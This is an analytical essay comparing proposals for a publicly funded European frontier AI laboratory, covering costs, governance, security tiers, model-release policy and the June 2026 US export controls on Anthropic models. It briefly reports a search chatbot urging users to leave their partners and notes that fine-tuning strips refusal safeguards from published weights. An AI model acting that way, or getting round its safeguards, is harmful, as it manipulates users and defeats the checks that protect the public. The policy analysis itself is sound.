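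The full budget is €31.5 billion over three years. The superchips cost €13 billion, buildings and cooling €6.5 billion, and the equipment that links the chips €5 billion. Another €4.5 billion would employ 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year, which is generous for a public body but well below what companies offer their best researchers. Energy and other running costs make up the remaining €2.5 billion. The €1.5 billion for energy looks too high, since the stated assumptions give about €0.9 billion, but the difference hardly changes the total.

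Juijn and colleagues call such a large investment the conservative choice. They argue that most customers will use only the best models, so a half-sized laboratory would produce almost nothing of value. They draw a curve on which returns turn positive only after a very large investment, but its numbers are invented for illustration. Apertus is a small counterexample, since it has found public users despite being far behind the frontier. Juijn and colleagues also argue that the laboratory could rent out its chips if the research failed. This would recover some of the money, though less each year as better chips came onto the market.

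The laboratory would also need more money soon. The Centre for Future Generations notes that AI chips last about four years on average and accepts that the initial sum cannot sustain the laboratory for long. The EU, member countries and companies would all contribute. The 2024 report also considers joint borrowing, which the EU used to raise more than €700 billion during the pandemic, but warns that the laboratory would need a credible plan to repay it.

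### A quick legal form

CAIRNE wants a treaty and only public funding. The Centre for Future Generations prefers a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body that combines public and private research funding and is set up under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The think tank commissioned The Good Lobby to compare six existing institutions, including CERN, and The Good Lobby found the Joint Undertaking the most suitable form. A Joint Undertaking allows competitive salaries, commercial products and members from outside the EU.

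The main advantage of a Joint Undertaking is speed. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, began work ten months after it was proposed, whereas founding CERN took about five years. But the European Court of Auditors reported that EuroHPC had managed to hire only 21 additional people, for a total of 36. The new laboratory would need 3,000. The think tank blames hiring restrictions that EuroHPC placed on itself and that a new body could avoid. A Joint Undertaking seems the better way to start quickly, but it would protect the laboratory less than a treaty would if EU policy changed.

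The founding members would be EU and European Economic Area countries together with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive research, while partial members would pay less and join only the less sensitive work. A country that leaked technology could lose its vote or its membership.

### Two levels of security

Most of the laboratory's research would be open, with only ordinary protection at the first or second level of RAND's security scale. Models that crossed a risk threshold, and some work on cybersecurity and other defensive technology, would move to an upper tier at the third or fourth level. Juijn and colleagues expect attacks with budgets of $1 million to $10 million. They want third-level protection for the weights immediately, and fourth-level checks on staff, including occasional tests of their integrity.

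They accept that the laboratory might later need the fifth and highest security level. If it succeeded, its model weights would be an obvious target for hostile states. Building at least one campus to that standard from the start would probably be cheaper than rebuilding it after a theft.

The upper tier would also house a unit for risk assessment, information sharing and disclosure. It would collect outside reports of AI threats and pass them to the authorities that could act on them. The unit would be independent of regulators, so that companies would have less reason to hide incidents from it. Governments could set up this part of the plan now, for a tiny fraction of the total cost.

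Petropoulos and colleagues would put government representatives in charge of the laboratory, with votes partly weighted by investment, and add two boards of independent experts. The Mission Alignment Board would conduct internal audits and publish parts of them. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on which programmes to expand and which models to distribute, and would audit the laboratory's safety rules. Both boards could embarrass the management, but neither could block a model by itself, and the governments would make the final decision.

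### What a public laboratory would do better

Juijn and colleagues argue that competition leads companies to neglect safety, and give several examples. Microsoft added an early version of GPT-4 to its search engine, and the chatbot tried to persuade users to leave their partners. OpenAI did not give one of its safety teams the compute it had publicly promised, and later disbanded the team. Google DeepMind acknowledged that its security could not stop states from stealing its models. OpenAI also made departing employees choose between their right to criticise the company and their equity, which in some cases made up most of their wealth.

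They say a public laboratory would involve a wider range of people, choose research for its value to society rather than its profit, and be more open about its work. They do not think regulation can achieve the same. Drafting of the EU's AI Act began in 2020, but some of its requirements apply only from 2027, and a developer that stays out of the European market can ignore them.

The case against the companies is good evidence that private developers need outside scrutiny, but weaker evidence that a public developer would behave better. Juijn and colleagues grant that governments often fail to serve the common good. Governments that had spent €30 billion to revive their economies would also have a strong reason to release a model on time. The reports describe the project as perhaps Europe's last chance to catch up, and they attribute the companies' carelessness to much the same pressure.

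Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, suggest that the laboratory could "swiftly leapfrog industry leaders" in its more open research, because companies invest far more in capability than in safety. This does not follow, because a small share of a company's very large budget can exceed a public laboratory's entire budget. Companies can also study their newest models before anyone else sees them. The laboratory's more likely advantage is that it could publish unwelcome results about its own or a competitor's model without losing customers.

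### Dependency or weakness

The multinational memo starts from the position of the countries that would join. The signatories call them "AI bridge powers", countries with significant talent, data and compute that cannot sustain frontier development alone. The lead drafter was Charles Martinet of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The others include researchers in France, Germany, Canada and South Korea, a member of the Future of Life Institute, and K. VijayRaghavan, a former chief scientific adviser to the Indian government.

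In their view, such countries face a choice between dependency and weakness. If they use American or Chinese models, the supplier's government could copy their data, charge more, keep the best models for itself or cut off access. The problem is worse for public services, because people can't switch tax offices the way they can switch chatbots. Countries that limit their use of foreign models avoid these dangers but fall behind in business, science and defence. The signatories compare four responses in a table they adapted from *Airbus for AI*.

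| Strategy | Competitive with the frontier? | Protects sovereignty? | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Partly, but the supplier can restrict access | No | Cheap at first, costly later |
| Adopt open models | No | Partly | Yes |
| Support national champions | Partly, because efforts are scattered | Partly, and foreign investors may own much of the company | No, because each country pays for the same infrastructure |
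| Form a multinational partnership | Yes, with pooled resources and good research choices | Yes, through shared control | Yes, because members share the cost |

They conclude that the partnership is the only viable way to reach the frontier while protecting sovereignty at a manageable cost. But the comparison is uneven, because the first three rows describe things countries already do, while the fourth describes an institution nobody has built. Europe's smaller attempt at pooling, OpenEuroLLM, has been disappointing so far.

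The memo is also too quick to dismiss open models. It puts their lag behind closed ones at more than six months in one place and three months in another, a difference that matters to a ministry deciding whether to wait. Its better arguments do not depend on the exact lag. Some licences restrict use, as Meta's does for most military purposes. Governments may also stop companies from publishing models once these become dangerous enough. The lag would then grow, and a country that relied on open models would have no warning.

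### The partnership's five features

The memo describes the partnership itself in much less detail than the Centre for Future Generations describes its laboratory. It has no budget, site or voting rule, because the signatories want to leave such choices to the founding members. They suggest five features:

- The partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than it has members, and could spread its compute more widely.
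- Members would contribute money, equipment, data or staff, and share the benefits through licences or other agreements.
- Responsible development would be a strategic goal and a way to attract researchers.
- Appointed leaders could act quickly under the supervision of member states.
- Research would include approaches that might reach the frontier without matching the companies' compute.

The memo leaves open whether the partnership would publish its models, license them or run them centrally. The first feature would gather enough researchers in one place to work on a common model without requiring every member to accept a single site. This is a reasonable compromise for Hoos, who had wanted a visible central facility.

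### Whether pooling can reach the frontier

The signatories are right that countries can share the fixed cost of training, but whether they can afford enough depends on how fast that cost rises. The memo projects the cost of the largest single training run and the largest single computing cluster, in billions of dollars:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
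| Leading compute cluster | 3 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

To project the cost of training, the signatories started from an estimate of $480 million for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, and multiplied it by 2.4 for each following year, the average annual growth between 2016 and 2024. For the cluster, they started from the $3 billion of hardware used for Grok 3 and multiplied by 1.9. The figures leave out researchers' pay and cover only one run or one cluster, while a leading company may build several a year.

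Other forecasts are much higher. The memo cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expected training runs of $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected clusters costing hundreds of billions by 2028. A group of rich countries could buy a $20 billion cluster. The Centre for Future Generations' plan includes €18 billion of chips and networking, though spread over as many as five campuses. If Aschenbrenner is right, even countries that pooled their money would need something close to wartime spending.

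The memo's optimism is hard to accept given its own compute figures. It estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. By its count, in October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, China had 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them. Even if those six countries had pooled all their counted chips, they would have had fewer than the 100,000 GPUs in a single cluster that xAI began using in 2024, according to Juijn and colleagues. Bridge powers outside the G7, such as South Korea and India, would add to the total, but many of the chips in any such pool already have other users.

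The signatories were relying mainly on machines that did not yet exist. They expected five European gigafactories to have more than 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027, which would be a large improvement. In 2026, by Ferrari's figures, Meta and OpenAI each had about forty times as many GPUs as all the EU's AI factories together.

A fairer comparison would count only the chips a company uses to train one model, because many of its other chips serve customers. On that basis, one or two completed gigafactories could probably train a model close to the frontier. Staying there would be much harder, since each new generation involves failed experiments as well as a final training run. The memo concedes that keeping up would probably take significantly more investment.

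The signatories propose to spend money more efficiently. They point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which came close to the leaders while spending less. But by the memo's own description both remained below the frontier, so they are good examples of how to follow it at lower cost. New research methods might close the gap, though nobody can plan a breakthrough for a particular year. If the partnership published one, the companies could use it too, with far more compute.

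The evidence on talent is also weaker than it looks. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 either come from a country other than the United States and China or work in one. That figure would include a researcher who left France twenty years ago and now has a well-paid job in California. It shows that many leading researchers have ties to these countries, but not that those who left would move back.

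The memo says the investment would not be all or nothing, because a partnership that fell short would still produce datasets, infrastructure and trained people. That is true and makes the plan less risky. But the signatories also say that only models competitive with the frontier would reduce the dangers of dependency and weakness, so a partnership that fell short would miss its main aim.

### The export controls of June 2026

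In 2024, the Centre for Future Generations warned that Europe could lose access to foreign models. Its best evidence was that Apple and Meta had withheld some AI products from the EU. A much stronger example came on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company shut off both models for every customer.

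Ten days earlier, the White House had issued an executive order inviting developers to submit advanced models for a pre-release review of up to 30 days. The law firm HSF Kramer notes in *License to model* (2026) that the order expressly created no licensing requirement. The June controls relied instead on the law governing exports of sensitive technology. Lawfare describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had stretched rules about transferring technology to cover merely using it.

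The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. A small group of American cybersecurity firms had regained access a few days earlier, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US gov't lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, Anthropic says*. Government pressure also led OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models at first to organisations vetted by federal officials, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

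These events confirm the simplest part of the dependency argument, that a foreign government can take a frontier model away from its users overnight, without new legislation or any quarrel with the countries where they live. Allies will also worry that American firms regained access first. The rules for the future were still unclear in October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, points out that the administration had not published its framework, and asks whether it would stop developers from sharing models with other governments.

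They are much weaker evidence that the United States will use AI to exploit its allies. The stated reason was national security, and reports linked the order to fears about cyberattacks. American customers also lost access. The interruption lasted less than three weeks and affected two models from one company, so a well-prepared hospital or ministry could have switched to another supplier or to an older open model kept in reserve. Such preparation costs far less than a frontier laboratory, and governments should do it whether or not they build one.

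A joint laboratory would protect its members better against a long interruption, but not completely. In a footnote, the signatories acknowledge that their plan assumes continued access to advanced hardware, much of it from American companies. The laboratory would therefore depend on US export controls on chips, which Washington has used for years and far more often than its new power over models. However, an export order can stop the next delivery of chips without switching off those already installed in Finland or France. With a four-year stock of chips, the members would have time to negotiate, which Anthropic's customers did not have.

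If an independent European laboratory built a model as useful to hackers as Mythos 5 seemed to be, its own safety rules might require it to restrict access, as the June order did. Members would gain a vote on the decision, but their hospitals and companies might still lose the model.

### Safety as a rule and as a selling point

The Centre for Future Generations would require its proposed laboratory to adopt a Safety and Security Framework. The framework would set levels of dangerous capability in advance, and the laboratory would tighten security and limits on release when a model reached them. For example, a model that passed a certain level in synthetic biology might need extra monitoring in use. A Responsible Governance Plan would specify when the institution itself needed more oversight. Petropoulos and colleagues want these decisions made early because managers would otherwise face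 them later under tremendous pressure.

These rules are still incomplete. Nobody has set the thresholds, and the laboratory's own leaders would help write the framework. The framework would mainly govern how the laboratory protects and releases a model, whereas MAGIC would stop building more capable systems if it could not prove them safe. The 25 per cent reserved for foundational research could fund work on better reasoning and fewer invented facts, which make a model more useful and capable as well as more reliable, so it is not a safety budget.

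The same reports also make a commercial case for trustworthiness. The Centre for Future Generations argues that European hospitals and manufacturers are slow to adopt AI because they do not trust it, so a reliable European model would raise productivity. This may well be true of everyday errors, but it is less convincing for severe harm, because a customer who wants accurate invoices has little reason to pay more for a model that cannot help someone else make a weapon.

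The memo presents safety almost entirely as a selling point. The signatories tell states that reliable AI is an unmet market need, and that countries with strong courts and data protection are well placed to supply it. They describe researchers' unease about secretive companies as "a strategic asset" for recruitment. This could work, since some scientists do have such concerns, and a laboratory full of them would probably be more careful. But responsible development is only one of five features that the partnership "could" have. The memo includes no test that a model must pass, no security standard for the weights and no person or body with the power to stop a training run.

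Some of the memo's other arguments would alarm people who worry mainly about severe harm. It lists stronger military capabilities among the benefits of membership. It also warns that AI may soon match the best AI researchers and speed up its own development. The memo treats this as a reason to join the race before the gap widens, while MAGIC's supporters would consider it a reason to stop. Bengio takes the danger seriously and still signed the memo, perhaps because a public laboratory with careful scientists seems better than leaving the work to a few companies. That argument holds only if the founders add the safety rules that the memo leaves out.

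They might find those rules hard to apply. In another footnote, the signatories say that a multinational project would find it harder than a single state to withhold its technology, because its members would have different interests. This is an advantage for a country afraid of losing access, but it could also make a dangerous model harder to withhold.

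## What would be published and what kept closed

A joint laboratory's promises about what it would publish would partly determine how easily it could withhold a dangerous model. On 2 December 2026, European leaders launched a new laboratory that is meant to produce breakthroughs "based on open science", according to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). That phrase could describe a laboratory that releases everything it makes or one that publishes papers but keeps its models closed.

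### Six things a laboratory can open

A laboratory can publish any combination of its papers, code, training data, weights, safety findings and the reasons for its decisions, and each choice helps different people. Papers and code show how to build a model, which is useful mainly to someone with thousands of chips. A laboratory that published its methods but withheld its weights would therefore help large companies and rival states more than universities. If it published the weights, a university could run the model without paying to train it, but could not fully explain the model's behaviour without the data and methods behind it.

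Safety findings include accident reports and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Decision records would show the public who approved a release and on what evidence. The table shows how the main proposals treat each item, with a dash where a proposal has no clear rule.

| Proposal | Papers | Code | Training data | Weights | Safety findings | Own decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIRNE (formerly CLAIRE) | Researchers keep academic freedom | – | Open to European researchers | – | – | – |
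| LAION | Open | Open | Researchers can inspect it | Open | Open | Elected institutions oversee them |
| Public AI | – | Open | Open | Open | Auditors have guaranteed access | Publicly accountable institutions make them |
| Centre for Future Generations | Open unless security requires secrecy | Usually open or under licence | – | Open, licensed or hosted, depending on risk | Public assessments | Progress reports and parts of audits are public |
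| Multinational memo | Members share findings | Members share joint secrets | Members pool it | Founding members decide | – | – |
| AI Safety Project | Open after internal review | – | – | Companies keep them | Open after internal review | – |
| Belfield's partnership | – | – | – | Closed, under high security | Possibly shared with China | Allies are consulted |
| MAGIC | Only after vetting | Only after vetting | – | Closed | Only after vetting | – |

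CAIRNE takes CERN as its model, but CERN's duty to publish is not among the six attributes it wants to copy. Its network would consist largely of academic laboratories, which normally publish their work, so its founders may have thought such a rule unnecessary.

Half of the proposals have no rule on publishing the laboratory's decisions. This is odd, because a record of who approved a model reveals far less than the model itself, and a closed laboratory has a greater need to show that it is behaving well. The Centre for Future Generations goes furthest, calling for whistleblower protection and public disclosure of what the laboratory's models can do, including models still in training. A team that hid information without a clear security reason could lose its programme. The think tank also warns that public bodies often account for every small expense but never explain why they started a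 large programme. Under MAGIC's secrecy rules, by contrast, an employee who believed that managers had ignored a failed test might commit a crime by telling the public.

### The case for open release

Ordinary software gives the best support for the claim that outside scrutiny finds faults. Anyone can read the code of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet. The project that maintains its core fixed more than a thousand security flaws in October 2026. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) attributes the figure to Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who added that AI was helping people find and fix such flaws faster than ever.

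Models are harder to repair. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that searching for a model's weaknesses takes a lot of time and money, that fixes are often difficult, and that a developer cannot make users install them. Tan and colleagues, who favour openness, concede that open models are often less safe than closed ones, partly because volunteers cannot pay for sustained safety work. Developers also make many decisions that affect safety while choosing the training data, long before any outsider sees the weights.

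Recent evidence shows how badly the scrutiny of closed models works. According to Tan and colleagues, when an auditor tests a model through a company's servers, the company may monitor the tests and be able to end them at any time. The auditor often can't tell which version of the model is answering, or whether it behaves the same way with ordinary customers. This is a strong reason for a public laboratory to give auditors dependable access, but a weaker reason to give everyone the weights. Some abilities do emerge only when very many people use a model, and Hausenloy and colleagues quote the head of Anthropic as saying that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people to discover some of what it can do. But the laboratory could let that many people use the model on its own servers without releasing the weights.

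Taxpayers who fund a model have a fair claim to benefit from it, and open release is the simplest way to let them benefit. LAION trained openCLIP on public supercomputers, and according to Tan and colleagues, people had downloaded versions of it more than 60 million times by January 2026. Researchers and companies could build on it without negotiating access.

But taxpayers can benefit even if the model weights aren't released for free. Tan and colleagues mention lighthouses, which ship owners support through dues, as one example of how to fund AI. A laboratory could likewise charge companies for licences and let schools and hospitals use its models for free. Free release also helps foreign competitors who contributed nothing. This matters little for a research tool like openCLIP, but governments hoping to revive their own industries would probably mind.

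The third argument for openness, that secrecy keeps AI in the hands of a few owners, is the most important one for a laboratory near the frontier. Companies protect their lead with contracts as well as secrets. OpenAI's terms, for instance, forbid customers to use its models' answers to build competing models. Closed coding tools also give companies a detailed record of how programmers solve problems. Open models give customers an alternative, and *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* notes that even American start-ups increasingly use Chinese ones. Licensing weights to many companies would also spread control, but a laboratory can refuse a licence or change its terms, while it cannot take back weights it has published.

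### The case for closure

That permanence is also the main reason not to publish. Seger and colleagues made this argument in 2023, when GPT-4 was a few months old and Meta had just released Llama 2. They thought open release had so far done much more good than harm, and that the models of the day were arguably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. But they expected some future models to be too dangerous to release, at least at first, because they might help people make biological weapons or attack essential infrastructure.

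If a laboratory discovers that a model it has published helps people make a weapon, it can issue a safer version, but anyone who wants the weapon will keep the old one. A laboratory can withdraw a model that it only hosts. When the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company could shut them off for every customer. Safety advocates would find this power reassuring, but the countries that lost access had reason to be alarmed, because a laboratory that can recall a model can also cut off its users.

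Safeguards are also easy to remove once a model's weights are published. A developer can train a model to refuse to help with a cyberattack, but anyone who has the weights can undo this by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen examples. Fine-tuning can also add abilities that the developer never tested.

The best recent evidence that criminals benefit from open models is the NCSC's November 2026 warning, described in Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The agency said attackers' costs had fallen largely because automated hacking software was widely available and worked with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to company-hosted models. The most prominent hacking program, Artex, began as the kind of tool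 security teams use to test their own defences, and attackers reportedly used it against the European Commission.

This is good evidence that attackers use open models, but it does not show how much difference openness makes, because the resellers were also giving them closed models. The NCSC also found that attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that the tools offered nothing a typical attacker could not already get. Open models seem to have made familiar attacks faster and cheaper, which is serious but much less severe than the extreme harm that Seger and colleagues feared.

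On 1 December, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier AI changes the risk for every organisation. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, although the test contained no planted flaw. Open models have so far followed the best closed ones within months, so a public laboratory near the frontier could soon have to decide whether to release a model with similar hacking abilities.

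Publishing a model would give it to defenders as well as attackers. Seger and colleagues accepted that openness usually helps defenders more than attackers in ordinary software, but expected the balance to shift as AI models became more capable. In September 2026, NCSC official Dave Chismon made a similar argument about AI in general, saying that defenders cannot yet use it as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Attacks had not visibly risen by then, but the NCSC saw a rise two months later.

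Theft by states is a more awkward argument for closure, because nobody needs to steal a published model. Theft is a danger only if a laboratory keeps its weights secret, and the laboratory then has reason to spend heavily on security. Companies already take the risk seriously. The multinational memo cites Anthropic's decision to add protections to its Claude Opus 4 model as a precaution, because the company could no longer rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction. If a laboratory kept its weights closed and they were then stolen, a hostile state would have a model that the laboratory's own universities lacked.

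Licences do not solve this problem. Meta forbids most military uses of Llama, but the memo lists a 2024 Reuters report that Chinese researchers had used it to build a model for military use.

### LAION's graded laboratories

LAION wanted its models to be open, but it also proposed a place for work too dangerous to do in the open. Schuhmann and colleagues modelled this on biology's four laboratory safety levels, where scientists handle the deadliest viruses, such as Ebola, only at the highest level. In LAION's version, internationally renowned experts would do high-risk AI research in laboratories with similar levels, under regulations made by democratic institutions. They would study developments that "broad scientific consensus" expected to do significant harm, design countermeasures in time, and then share their results with other researchers and the public.

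The analogy usefully separates studying a dangerous model from distributing it, but it helps less in deciding which containment level a model needs. A biologist usually knows which virus is in a sample before opening it, whereas a developer learns much of what a model can do only after training it. A cautious laboratory would therefore have to train every large model at a high containment level and relax the restrictions as test results came in. This reverses LAION's preference for openness from the start.

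The test is also hard to apply because scientists disagree deeply about which AI developments threaten severe harm. A laboratory that waited for broad consensus would rarely use its highest level. A panel that could classify a model by majority vote and explain its reasons would be more practical.

Biosafety levels mainly govern where people may handle a virus and do much less to limit what they may publish. LAION's petition also separates handling from publication, but its rules on publication are incomplete. It has no exception for findings that could themselves help an attacker, such as a detailed account of how a model designed a toxin. It also doesn't specify whether a model from the highest level could ever become open source like the others.

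Hausenloy and colleagues show that even research meant to improve safety can have this problem. One of their ideas is to get the same abilities from a smaller and therefore more controllable model. If MAGIC published the method, a less careful developer could use it to make the largest available model much more capable. They therefore propose vetting research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. The danger is real, but applying this rule to everything would also do harm, because some safety research, such as better ways of detecting deception, would do the most good if every developer could use it.

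### Release after a risk check

The Centre for Future Generations has the most developed compromise. It would match the form of release to the danger of the model, an idea it takes from the 2023 paper by Seger and colleagues:

- The laboratory would publish the weights of its less dangerous models so that start-ups and others could build on them.
- If a model were too risky to publish, qualified companies could receive the weights under a secure licence, in exchange for funding the laboratory's programmes.
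- If a model raised extreme security concerns, the laboratory would keep the weights and let customers use the model on its own servers.

Releases would depend on the risk thresholds in the laboratory's safety framework. Member governments would decide on important releases after advice from the Scaling and Deployment Board. Because major decisions would need a weighted supermajority, a few large contributors might be able to block or at least delay a release.

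Seger and colleagues say a proper risk check must cover both the model as the laboratory built it and the ways someone might fine-tune it or combine it with other software. Testers therefore have to attempt some of the misuse themselves, which takes skilled people and a secure place to work, such as one of LAION's graded laboratories. Seger and colleagues also recommend separate standards for each component of a model, because publishing the code alone creates different risks from publishing the code and weights together.

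The three forms of release would give the laboratory a financial reason to restrict access to its models. It would earn little from open models, more from licences and perhaps most from hosting, which the Centre for Future Generations thinks could bring in more money than its programmes cost. If the laboratory had to replace its chips every four years, it might be tempted to overstate the risks of releasing a model openly. The governments would also have a financial interest, because they might share the surplus. An independent board that published its risk assessments would make overstated risks harder to hide.

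A more practical weakness of licensing is that every licensee would hold a complete copy of the weights. Fifty licensees would give a thief fifty more places to steal them from, and the thief would choose the least secure. The laboratory could require all licensees to match its own security, but most start-ups could not afford to.

The think tank describes controls becoming stricter as models become more capable. Seger and colleagues add that controls could also loosen, since a model that is too dangerous to publish today may become safe once defences improve. A laboratory could review its closed models every year and publish the weights of those that no longer added much to what attackers could already do, so that universities would eventually get them.

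### Research access without the weights

Scientists can study a model's internal workings without having a copy of it. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service that Tan and colleagues describe, lets them run such experiments remotely. It now offers models whose weights are already public, but a public laboratory could build a similar service for closed ones. The laboratory would still have to limit what leaves its servers, because very detailed access might help someone copy the model.

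Tan and colleagues also propose that governments make access for auditors a condition of public funding. The developer would keep a copy of each version so that auditors could confirm which one they had tested, and a separate organisation would run the computers. Tan and colleagues cite a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels" from AVERI, a new institute for auditing AI. The lowest level is limited testing by outsiders, which is roughly what private audits do now. The highest would be reliable enough to support an international treaty. A laboratory whose members were states would have good reason to aim for the upper levels, since each member would want proof that the others were not hiding anything.

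It would be better for an independent panel to decide which researchers get in, judging applicants on their competence and the security risk. If the laboratory's managers decided, they could turn away their sharpest critics.

This kind of access would allow most of the scrutiny that advocates of openness want, but it would be of little help to a company that wanted to build a product on the model or a ministry that feared losing access to it.

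### The memo's release clause

The 2025 multinational memo leaves this question to the founding members. Under endnote 30, they could license the models, run them centrally for members, release them openly, do something else, or combine several of these. The signatories assume licensing "for illustrative purposes" but do not recommend it. They suggest that all members could share the licensing rights, or that benefits could depend on how much each member had contributed. They give no test for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

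Leaving the choice open makes it easier to recruit members with different aims, but the memo's economic argument works only if the members restrict access in some way. The signatories promise companies in member countries "privileged" access to the models, and an open model would give their American and Chinese competitors the same access. The signatories also note that frontier developers rely on trade secrets more than patents, and want members to share the secrets they develop together. Unlike a patented invention, which is still protected after publication, a trade secret loses its value as soon as one member leaks it. The partnership would therefore need common rules on secrecy even if its members were not worried about severe harm.

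If the partnership succeeded, its members' security agencies would probably press it to keep dangerous weights closed, as the signatories expect to happen in the leading AI states. Founders who wanted open release would have to write it into the agreement before the first strong model existed, with a clear exception for dangerous models.

### One model under every proposal

Suppose a laboratory trains a model to help with chemistry and materials science, and the model is excellent at this but tests show it is also very good at finding flaws in software. This could easily happen by accident, because both tasks benefit from careful reasoning about complicated problems. The model could then help a software company repair its products or help a criminal break into them.

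CAIRNE's scientists could publish the model like any other result. The "AI manifesto" its founders wanted might include an instruction to wait, but nobody would have the power to enforce it.

LAION would also publish by default. If there were broad agreement that the model would do significant harm, experts would study it in a secure laboratory and prepare countermeasures, such as fixing the software it could break into. The petition does not settle what would happen to the weights after that. Public AI advocates might prefer open weights too, but their principles would also allow a service like the Public AI Inference Utility to host the model for chemists and block requests to search for software flaws. Users would sometimes get around the block, but the operator could see what they were doing and close their accounts.

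Under the Centre for Future Generations' plan, the Scaling and Deployment Board would compare the model with the threshold for cyberattacks, and the member governments would probably choose to host it. The plan is more likely to fail earlier, when managers assign each programme to a security tier before its main work begins. A materials science project would probably start in the lower, open tier with several universities as partners, and they might already have copies of the model by the time anyone noticed its cyberattack capability. To prevent this, managers would have to review the tier at every major stage of training.

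The memo's founding members would have to negotiate, because their chemical companies would want licences quickly and their armed forces might want to keep some of the security flaws secret for use against enemies. If the members licensed the model widely, as in the illustrative assumption, many companies would receive an excellent hacking tool as well as a chemistry tool.

In Belfield's partnership, the model would stay in a secure American cluster until it had passed rigorous testing, and the US government would make the final decision after consulting its allies. European scientists might get access before Chinese ones, but the US would set the terms.

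The AI Safety Project would never train such a model. Its researchers might find the same capability in a company's model, review the finding internally and warn the company, which would decide whether to release the model. The Frontier AI Collaborative would restrict transfers of the weights and exclude states it did not trust.

MAGIC would try to avoid the problem by starting with narrow scientific models, which might never learn to search software for flaws. If a general model learned to do this, MAGIC would keep the model closed and share only its discoveries, such as a new battery material, after checking that they were safe. The weights could still be stolen, but this would protect them better than any of the other plans. However, a chemist elsewhere could not ask the model a question, and MAGIC's staff would choose which problems it worked on.

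A better response would combine parts of several proposals. The laboratory could first give supervised access to the people who maintain essential software, let them fix the flaws the model finds, and then host the model for scientists. It could publish the weights later if a new risk check allowed it. This would not remove the danger, because the model would still find flaws in new software and many organisations are slow to install fixes. The delay would also achieve little if an equally good model were already free to download. The laboratory would therefore have to estimate how long it would take for such a model to appear, and how much of that time the fixes would need.

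## Who could use the laboratory, govern it and share the returns

Even a laboratory that published all its work would have to decide who could use its computers and who could vote. Access to a joint laboratory can mean computer time, use of the finished models, or a say in what the laboratory builds. The table shows what each plan offers. A dash means the plan has no clear rule.

| Proposal | Time on the machines | Use of finished models | Vote |
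|---|---|---|---|
| CAIRNE | Visiting scientists from the network | – | Member states |
| LAION | Researchers, with no rule for dividing the time | Anyone | Elected institutions in participating countries have oversight |
| Centre for Future Generations | Research programmes, then paying companies if there is spare capacity | Anyone, licensed firms or customers, depending on risk | Full members, partly by investment |
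| Multinational memo | Possibly in proportion to contributions | Members first, probably under licence | Member states, rule undecided |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | – | Mainly countries that companies serve badly | – |
| Belfield's partnership | The partnership's own developers | Users or licensed bodies in allied countries | The US government decides |
| MAGIC | Selected staff, possibly a remote service for others | Member states, once MAGIC judges a system safe | Member states, rule undecided |

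Most plans offer one kind of access widely and restrict another. LAION would give its models to the whole world, but only the participating countries would oversee the facility. MAGIC would admit almost any state but keep nearly all of its members' scientists away from the machines. Belfield's allies could use the models without a formal vote. Which plan suits a country depends on what it lacks. A hospital needs a working model, while a government afraid of losing access needs a vote or its own copy of the weights.

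### Dividing the machines

Two projects cannot use the same chip at once, so someone has to ration computing time. Operators of public supercomputers usually invite researchers to apply for it and ask other scientists to judge the applications. Europe's AI factories also allocate it through calls for applications, with several modes of access, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories*.

Peer review gives a good idea a chance even if its inventor has no money, but it takes time and favours established groups that know how to write a bid. A larger difficulty for a laboratory that trains frontier models is that one project can crowd out all the others. A two-month training run on the 100,000-accelerator machine LAION wanted for open research would use about 144 million GPU hours, enough to repeat the final training run of Switzerland's Apertus 24 times. Reviewers can compare two chemistry projects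 on their merits, but choosing between one frontier model and two dozen national ones is a political decision. LAION never explained who would make it.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* suggests in a note that members could receive access in proportion to what they contribute. Finance ministers would probably like this, because they could see what they were buying. But contributions in kind, such as hospital records, would be hard to convert into GPU hours. If every member used its share for its own projects, the partnership would also lose the pooled computing power that was the reason for forming it. To prevent this, members would have to reserve time for joint training runs before dividing the rest.

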